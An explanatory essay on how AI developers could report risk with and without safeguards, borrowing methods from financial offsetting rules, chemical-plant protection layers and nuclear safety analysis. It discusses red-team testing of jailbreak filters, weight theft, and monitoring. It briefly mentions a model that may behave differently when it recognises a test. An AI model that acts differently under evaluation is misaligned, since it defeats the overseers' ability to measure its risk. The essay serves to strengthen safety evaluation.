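A bank often owes money to a company that also owes it money. Reporting only the difference would shrink the bank's balance sheet and could hide how much it has at stake. International accounting rules generally prohibit such offsetting, according to IFRScommunity's *Offsetting of Financial Instruments (IAS 32)*, but IAS 32 requires it for financial assets and liabilities that meet two conditions.

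According to the UK tax authority's manual (*CFM21290*), a company can report a net figure if it has a legally enforceable right to set off what it owes against what it is owed, and intends either to settle the difference or to settle both amounts at the same moment. Even a brief gap between the two payments would expose the company to credit risk on the full amount it is owed.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1256/2012* (2012), which a 2023 regulation has since replaced, the first condition requires that the right not depend on a future event. The right must also be enforceable in the normal course of business, in a default, and in the insolvency of the company or any of its counterparties. A staff paper from the IASB, the board that sets these accounting standards, explains that a net amount represents what a company is really owed only if the company can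 enforce net settlement in all situations.

An invented bank has two positions with one trading partner, which then becomes insolvent and pays 40% of what it owes:

| Position | Amount | If the offset holds | If the offset fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner owes the bank | €100 million | Bank collects €4 million of the €10 million difference | Bank collects €40 million |
| Bank owes the partner | €90 million | The claim cancels this debt | Bank pays €90 million |

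The bank loses €6 million if the offset holds and €60 million if it fails. A balance sheet that listed only the €10 million difference would not show that the bank could lose €60 million.

IFRS 7, the standard on disclosing financial instruments, therefore requires companies to publish the gross amounts even when they are allowed to offset them. Companies also have to show reductions that don't meet the conditions in IAS 32, such as a right to set off debts only after a default. For the invented bank's €100 million asset, the required figures would be:

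| Figure in the notes, in millions of euros | Both conditions met | Right applies only after a default |
|---|---|---|
| Gross amount | 100 | 100 |
| Amount set off | 90 | 0 |
| Net amount on the balance sheet | 10 | 100 |
| Further reduction from netting agreements or collateral | 0 | 90 |
| Amount left after all reductions | 10 | 10 |

The last row is the same in both columns, but readers can see that the second bank's figure depends on a conditional right, which the company also has to describe. The further reduction can't exceed the amount on the balance sheet, so a bank with excess collateral on one claim can't use it to make its total exposure look smaller.

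### Engineers count only the layers that qualify

Chemical plants use many overlapping safeguards, such as alarms, relief valves and automatic shutdowns. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified way to decide whether they are sufficient. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) says the use of LOPA has grown greatly since a book on the method came out in 2001.

Engineers apply LOPA to one cause and one consequence at a time. They estimate how often the cause would lead to the accident with no protective layers, multiply by each layer's chance of failing when needed, and compare the result with the risk the company is willing to tolerate. AIChE's *LOPA* defines a layer of protection as a safeguard that meets three conditions:

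- It is effective, meaning that it prevents the accident when it works as designed.
- It is independent of the event that starts the accident and of the parts of other layers.
- It is auditable. The consultancy Primatech explains that staff must be able to check periodically that the layer works and achieves its claimed failure rate, with testing and maintenance systems in place.

In an invented example, the controller that keeps a fuel tank from overfilling fails once every ten years, and each failure would cause a spill if nothing else stopped it. The unmitigated frequency is then 0.1 spills a year. The company tolerates at most one spill in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year.

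| Safeguard | Claimed chance of failure | Does it qualify? | Chance of failure used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm that tells an operator to close the inlet | 10% | No, because it uses the controller's level sensor | 100% |
| Automatic shut-off with its own sensor and valve | 1% | Yes | 1% |
| Backup drain with no means of testing it | 10% | No, because nobody can audit it | 100% |

Multiplying all the claimed figures gives one spill in 100,000 years, a tenth of the rate the company allows. Counting only the shut-off gives one in 1,000 years, which is ten times the allowed rate. If the company gave the alarm its own sensor, the alarm would qualify and the plant would just meet the company's limit.

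This is cruder than the common-cause calculation for AI safeguards, because an alarm that is only partly dependent on the controller gets no credit. But the engineers don't have to estimate how often the two would fail together, the number that AI developers lack.

### Nuclear facilities are analysed without their controls

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns nuclear processing plants, laboratories and waste stores. Federal rules require a safety analysis for each facility that poses a significant hazard, and DOE's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014) sets out an accepted way to write it. Operators who use this method must estimate how likely and how harmful each accident would be, "assuming the absence of preventive and mitigative controls". They then repeat the analysis with the controls included.

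DOE (2026) says in its answers to frequently asked questions that the 2014 method draws on over 20 years' experience with its predecessor. But DOE's sites have not widely adopted the 2014 method, according to *Implementation of Department of Energy Standard 3009-2014* by the DNFSB, an independent federal safety board. The board considers the 2014 requirements significantly clearer than the old ones and has found cases where using them could lead to important safety improvements.

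Operators use the analysis without controls to identify which controls they must not lose. Suppose a fire would expose somebody at the site boundary to a radiation dose of 100 rem, and filters that stop 99% of the material would reduce the dose to 1 rem. DOE classes a public dose of 25 rem or more as high. The filters therefore need strict standards of design and maintenance, because the dose without them would be 100 rem. A manager who saw only the 1 rem figure might think that repairs to the filters could wait.

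The gross figure doesn't always need to be precise. If the dose without controls would clearly be far above DOE's guideline, operators don't have to calculate it, because they already know they need the strictest class of control. They still have to calculate the dose with controls, unless the controls prevent the release altogether.

### Is inherent risk a fiction?

Some risk practitioners would rather drop inherent risk. Their main complaint is that nobody can say what "without controls" means. A bank without controls would have no locks, no passwords and no vetting of staff, so nearly every risk would be extreme and the ratings wouldn't help managers decide what to deal with first. Nobody has data on such a bank either, so the rating is a guess, and managers who want their controls to look valuable have a reason to guess high. These critics prefer to estimate the current risk and then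 ask how it would change if a particular control were better, worse or missing.

DOE accepts part of this argument. Its method allows for assumptions that make an accident physically meaningful. If a building has permanent soft flooring, for example, there is no point in calculating what would happen if a container fell on a hard floor. DOE deals with the problem by specifying which controls an operator may assume and which it has to leave out. An AI developer could draw up a similar list:

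| Type of control | May the operator assume it works? | Nuclear example | Comparable AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, and able to survive the accident | Yes | A container strong enough to survive a fall | Dangerous material left out of the training data, if an attacker can't train it back in |
| Active | No | Fire suppression | Input and output filters |
| Action by staff during the accident | No | An operator who stops the process | Staff who close an account or stop a training run |
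| Administrative rule | No, apart from limits on the amount of hazardous material | A ban on storing flammable items | A usage policy |

Operators have to document their assumptions and protect whatever those assumptions depend on. If the analysis relies on soft flooring, for instance, the operator may have to treat the flooring as safety equipment.

The other fields also avoid imagining an organisation with no controls at all. Auditors leave out only the controls related to the item they are examining, and judge inherent risk by features such as the item's complexity or how much it depends on estimates. LOPA starts from how often equipment fails in real plants. The gross amounts under IFRS 7 are assets and debts that the company has already recorded.

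The critics are right to object to a rating of "high inherent risk" that doesn't say which controls it leaves out. Their objection is much weaker against a measured result with named safeguards removed, such as a model's score with its filters off. Their alternative also produces a kind of gross figure whenever it removes a control, and removing controls one at a time can hide what would happen if several failed together. If System B caused ten harmful events a year with two independent filters that each missed 10% of attempts, it would cause 100 with either filter alone and 1,000 with neither, but an analyst who removed only one filter at a time would not find the last figure.

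### What carries over to AI

The auditors' rule on testing applies almost unchanged to AI filters. A developer that hasn't tested a filter against the attackers it is meant to stop should report the same risk with and without the filter. The test also has to cover how the filter operated over the whole period. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic's biology filters had run consistently could have found the gap in contractor chats.

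Testing every third year would be far too infrequent for AI models, since developers often replace them within months. The stricter rules for changes and significant risks fit better. Under them, a developer would retest its safeguards whenever it changed them or the model and, where the gross risk was high, would rely only on recent tests.

The form of disclosure in IFRS 7 also carries over. It would separate the reduction that a developer has shown from any further reduction it merely expects. Suppose System B's developer believes that its filter misses 0.1% of attempts, but its 300 clean trials support only an upper bound of 1%. The disclosure would look like this:

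| System B | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|
| Gross risk | 1,000 |
| Reduction supported by tests | 990 |
| Net risk supported by tests | 10 |
| Further reduction the developer expects | 9 |
| Net risk if the developer is right | 1 |

The EU Code's comparison of risk with and without safeguards roughly covers the first and last rows, but it doesn't require the split between them.

The accounting rule that an offset must remain enforceable in insolvency is a useful model for safeguards, because they matter most when something has gone wrong. Under this rule, refusal training can be counted as reducing the risk from public access, but not the risk from theft of the model. The comparison has limits. Lawyers can judge from the contract and the relevant law whether a bank may set off its debts, but developers can't establish from documents that a filter will work, and even a good filter stops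 only some attacks.

AI developers can borrow LOPA's conditions for counting a layer, but not the failure rates used in process safety. AIChE publishes guidance on choosing those rates for plant equipment, but AI safeguards lack long operating records and face opponents who look for their weaknesses. When DOE operators judge whether a chain of human errors is plausible, they consider possible motives "short of intent to cause harm", which excludes deliberate sabotage, whereas misuse of AI is usually deliberate. Developers therefore need their own evidence for the miss rate, from tests by attackers who adapt to the safeguards.

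Auditing is a closer match in this respect, because people who commit fraud also try to get around controls. Auditors treat fraud as a significant risk, so they have to test any control they rely on against it in the current audit. But an auditor who gives the controls no credit can still examine the transactions and correct the accounts before publication. An AI developer can't make up for an untested filter by examining attacks afterwards if a single successful attack could kill thousands of people. The developer has to restrict the model or add and test another safeguard.

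## What must be shown before a net figure can be relied on?

A net figure is only as good as the evidence for the reductions in it. Before relying on one, a reader should check that the developer has met seven conditions:

1. The developer gives the gross result beside the net one.
2. It lists every pathway to harm, including those with no safeguard.
3. It has tested each safeguard it counts in the form in which the safeguard runs.
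4. The testers included capable attackers and people from outside the company.
5. It has set an upper limit on how often safeguards fail together for a shared reason.
6. It adds a safety margin and states its size.
7. It states what would void the figure and when the figure expires.

### Why each condition matters

The gross result lets a reader check the net one. For example, without knowing that System B's gross risk is 1,000 harmful events a year, a reader could not tell that supporting its claim of one a year takes about 3,000 clean trials. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers record both figures for their riskiest model, along with the person responsible for managing the risk. If the gross result is only a test score, the developer can still report it and say which version it tested.

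Net risk is a sum over pathways, so leaving one out makes the total too low. A developer can follow guidance carefully and still omit a pathway, because the guidance may not cover it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers misuse of a deployed system but not theft of the model. OpenAI's framework for regulators covers externally released models, but it covers internal use only for some risks from circumventing oversight.

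Testing a different version of a safeguard from the one in use can make it look better than it is. Clymer and colleagues let their hypothetical developer test a stand-in, provided that it is no stronger than the deployed version, but even a small difference needs justification. In their test, the developer repairs weaknesses after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, while in deployment it does so only every 24 hours. Faster repairs would normally make the safeguards look better than they are. They rely on an expert judgement that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, and if that judgement is wrong, the measured miss rate may be too low. An untested safeguard should get no credit, as with untested controls in an audit.

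A miss rate also depends on who is attacking. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, such as higher usage limits or even the model's weights. Clymer and colleagues would pay red-team members large sums for getting past the safeguards and give them no shares in the company. They would also avoid training the safeguards on the team's attacks, except through routine repairs, because the safeguards might end up stopping only those testers.

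Outside testers are necessary because the developer benefits from a low figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared 12 companies' policies and found that only OpenAI and the technology company G42 described outside checks on their misuse safeguards. Both left the checks to their own discretion. The review covered an older version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on selecting external reviewers and giving them access, and the company publishes regular Risk Reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, calls the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

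When several safeguards protect one pathway, the developer should test them jointly or count only the best one. A single failure can also disable safeguards on several pathways. Suppose somebody with a stolen administrator account could switch off the public filter, open vetted accounts and copy the weights. Adding up the pathways would still give the right average risk if each miss rate included this possibility, but most of the gross risk could occur in a single year. The developer should therefore also list any such failures.

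A statistical bound allows only for chance in the test sample. The safety margin allows for differences between the test and real use, such as outages and new attacks. Its size is a judgement, so readers need to see it separately. Otherwise they may add a second margin or assume there is none. A very large margin can also cause problems. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

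Every figure also needs an expiry date, because attackers keep finding new methods. The argument by Clymer and colleagues covers only one month. To check whether a month was short enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices need time to use the answers to cause harm. A developer that restricted access within a month would therefore do so before risk crossed the limit.

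Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*. If the evidence for a figure is good for only one month and reports are six months apart, the figure will be out of date for five of those months unless the company updates it in between. Some events should void a figure at once, such as the publication of a universal jailbreak or the discovery that a filter was off for some customers.

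### A worked example

A hypothetical System C has a gross risk of 1,000 harmful events a year: 940 through public access, 40 through vetted access and 20 through stolen weights. Its developer claims that the public filter misses 0.1% of attempts, that its checks on vetted customers miss 5%, and that its security fails to stop 5% of thefts. At those rates, net risk is 3.94 events a year.

The evidence supports much less. The public filter stopped all 300 requests in a test, which gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate. Nobody has tested the checks on vetted customers, so those checks get no credit. Outside specialists tried to steal the weights, and their results support a miss rate of at most 20% for the safeguards against theft.

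| Pathway | Gross risk | Claimed miss rate | Claimed net risk | Supported miss rate | Supported net risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | 940 | 0.1% | 0.94 | 1% | 9.4 |
| Vetted access | 40 | 5% | 2 | 100% | 40 |
| Stolen weights | 20 | 5% | 1 | 20% | 4 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **3.94** | | **53.4** |

The supported figure is more than 13 times the claimed one. Vetted access accounts for 4% of gross risk but 75% of supported net risk, because the supported figure includes 40 events that the developer has no evidence yet that its checks would prevent. The checks may work as well as the developer believes, and true net risk could be close to 3.94, so the 75% share doesn't show that vetted customers are the main danger.

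The breakdown also shows where more testing would help most. A small test of the checks on vetted access would be far more useful than a large test of the public filter. If the public filter passed 3,000 trials without a miss, supported net risk would fall from 53.4 to about 45. If the developer instead staged 200 realistic attempts to misuse vetted access and its checks stopped 190, as a 5% miss rate would predict, the 95% upper bound on that pathway's miss rate would be about 8%, and supported net risk would fall to about 17.

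A report on System C should give all three totals, because each answers a different question:

| Figure | Events a year | What a reader should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Gross risk | 1,000 | Which version did the testers use, which safeguards did they remove, and how hard did they try to bring out its abilities? |
| Net risk supported by tests | 53.4 | Did the tests resemble real attacks on the safeguards in use? Which pathway contributes most? When does the figure expire? |
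| Net risk the developer expects | 3.94 | What evidence would close the gap, and when will the developer have it? |

An error in the gross figure carries over to the other two. If weak elicitation led the developer to underestimate gross risk by half on every pathway, correcting the error would double all three totals.

The figure of 53.4 doesn't yet include a safety margin. If the developer assumes that the two tested safeguards miss twice as many attempts in use as the tests allow, and that each is off 1% of the time, supported net risk rises to about 76. The report should give both figures.

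The list also omits the developer's own use. If that pathway would cause 30 events a year without safeguards, and nobody has tested the safeguards on it, the figure without the margin should be 83.4.

### Linking safeguards to capability

Even a well-supported net figure describes one model at one time. Campos and colleagues propose a way to decide in advance how much stronger the safeguards must be when a model becomes more capable. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, preferably stated as a probability and severity of harm over a period. It then chooses a key risk indicator to track the danger, such as a score on a capability test, and a key control indicator to track the strength of the safeguards, such as the number of conversations users jailbreak each month.

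The developer sets thresholds for these indicators in pairs, so that when a model reaches a risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the matching control threshold. In the paper's invented example, the risk indicator is Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. If a model scores 60%, the developer must secure the weights to a specified level to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

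Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. For one pathway with a known gross risk, the relation is simple:

**highest acceptable miss rate = risk tolerance ÷ gross risk**

With a tolerance of ten harmful events a year, it gives these requirements:

| Gross risk, events a year | Highest acceptable miss rate | Clean trials needed to support it |
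|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | About 30 |
| 1,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

If gross risk rises tenfold, the safeguard must fail a tenth as often to keep net risk the same, and the test must be ten times as large to show that it does. A developer that keeps the same filter and test for increasingly capable models will therefore eventually exceed its risk tolerance, even if the filter works as well as before.

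System C meets this tolerance according to its developer's claim, but the evidence doesn't support that claim. Closing the vetted programme would cut supported net risk to 13.4. If the public filter then stopped another 170 test requests without missing any, the total would be just under ten. Under the proposal, developers that can't reach the required control level must pause development. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice developers may have to limit capability instead.

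The proposal depends on knowing how a test score relates to real harm. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds. The experts might say, for instance, which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would then form the test. But Campos and colleagues admit that links between test scores and harm are still hard to establish.

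Who chooses the tolerance also matters. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to choose it, as in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Companies are far from following this scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the 12 companies had set a measurable threshold for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None had shown in advance that its pairs of thresholds would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. The review's criteria come from Campos and colleagues, and the two papers share several authors. Its low scores therefore measure how closely companies follow this particular scheme and don't show how dangerous their models are.

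### Do current frameworks imply too much confidence?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, has published a broader criticism. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers' policies suggest a better understanding of the risks than anyone has. These are the authors' views, not necessarily those of MIRI as a whole. The essay examines five frameworks published by March 2025, so some details are out of date, but its main arguments apply to any net figure.

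A model can score below a threshold and still have the dangerous ability being tested. Collman and colleagues found that none of the five frameworks adequately allowed for such missed detections or included a way to estimate how likely they were.

Another argument is that developers can list only the pathways they foresee. A person or capable model trying to cause harm will search for one the developers missed, so covering 99% of the possible pathways might stop only 1% of attacks.

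Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate their total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the error rate of their tests and the remaining risk they will accept, and to explain each number. They would include even a rough guess at the risk from unforeseen pathways, because it can affect decisions. For example, a 20% chance of disaster calls for a different response from a 0.2% chance.

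For System C, such a guess could be larger than all the measured risk in the developer's claimed total. Suppose unforeseen pathways would add 5% to its gross risk, or 50 events a year, and no safeguard covers them. The claimed net risk would rise from 3.94 to 53.94 events a year, and the supported figure would rise from 53.4 to 103.4.

Parts of the essay are too sweeping. It says that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of a model's release, but Anthropic's best filters withstood thousands of hours of attack in testing. Its authors also think that superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster, which many readers will doubt. But the arguments about missed detections and incomplete lists don't depend on that belief, and they are hard to answer with better tests alone.

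### The case for deciding without a number

Other writers would rely on a qualitative safety case and revise it as evidence arrives, partly because the numbers are so uncertain. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. They found that this was difficult, but also that making the estimate can improve the safety case. A developer could therefore use rough numbers to find weak points in its argument without basing the decision on the numbers.

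For this to work, the safety case has to influence what the developer does. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI safety cases for focusing on the decision to release a model and relying on finding no problems at that point. They argue that aerospace systems are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case is a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms a decision. Bowen and colleagues consider safety cases insufficient because, on their reading, a developer can stop testing once it has one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues respond that engineers keep reviewing a safety case until they retire the system.

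An episode at OpenAI supports both sides. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that staff had used internally for long tasks. It had failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured, much as Collman and colleagues would expect. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control, then restored limited access. A safety case should be revised in this way, but revision worked here because the company noticed the failures and could still correct them, and it can't help if the first failure is a catastrophe.

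Developers can also revise a safety case for the worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Developers can have good reasons to drop a rule. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite says some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI's analysts think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

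A developer that changes its evidence and its risk limit at the same time can always pass its own test. It should therefore keep the limit fixed while it revises the argument, and justify any later change to the limit separately. Under that rule, a qualitative safety case can guide decisions even when nobody can calculate a reliable net figure.

### What developers can show today

Developers could already meet several of the seven conditions, but others depend on methods that don't yet exist.

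| Condition | Can developers meet it today? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Gross result beside the net one | Mostly, for biology and cyber misuse | Gross results are usually test scores, not harmful events a year |
| Every pathway listed | In part | Nobody can show that a list is complete |
| Safeguards tested as deployed | Yes, for refusals and filters | Vetting and protection against theft are harder to test realistically |
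| Capable and outside testers | In part | Testers may not match a state, and companies control most of the access |
| Shared causes of failure bounded | In part | Joint tests cover only the attacks that testers try |
| Safety margin stated | Yes | Nobody has an agreed method for choosing its size |
| Voiding events and expiry stated | Yes | Developers have little experience of how quickly safeguards weaken |

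The conditions marked "yes" can be met without a scientific breakthrough, so a developer that leaves them out should explain why. For those marked "in part", the developer can describe the limits of its evidence, for example that its tests cover novices but not state actors.

Sometimes a developer should not give a net figure. Clymer and colleagues say their method is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests, because attackers don't have to get past the safeguards many times. It is also hard to justify when there are many routes to harm, since no set of test requests can easily represent them all. It may fail when harm could follow within days, before the developer can respond. A developer should also withhold the figure if its model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

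When a developer withholds a net figure, it should still publish the gross result, describe the safeguards and say that it can't estimate their effect. It can also withhold the net figure for just one pathway. System C's developer could report that public access and theft would cause at most 13.4 events a year, that vetted access would cause 40 without safeguards, and that the effect of the checks on vetted access is unknown. Whoever approves the vetted access programme would then have to decide as if those checks did not exist.
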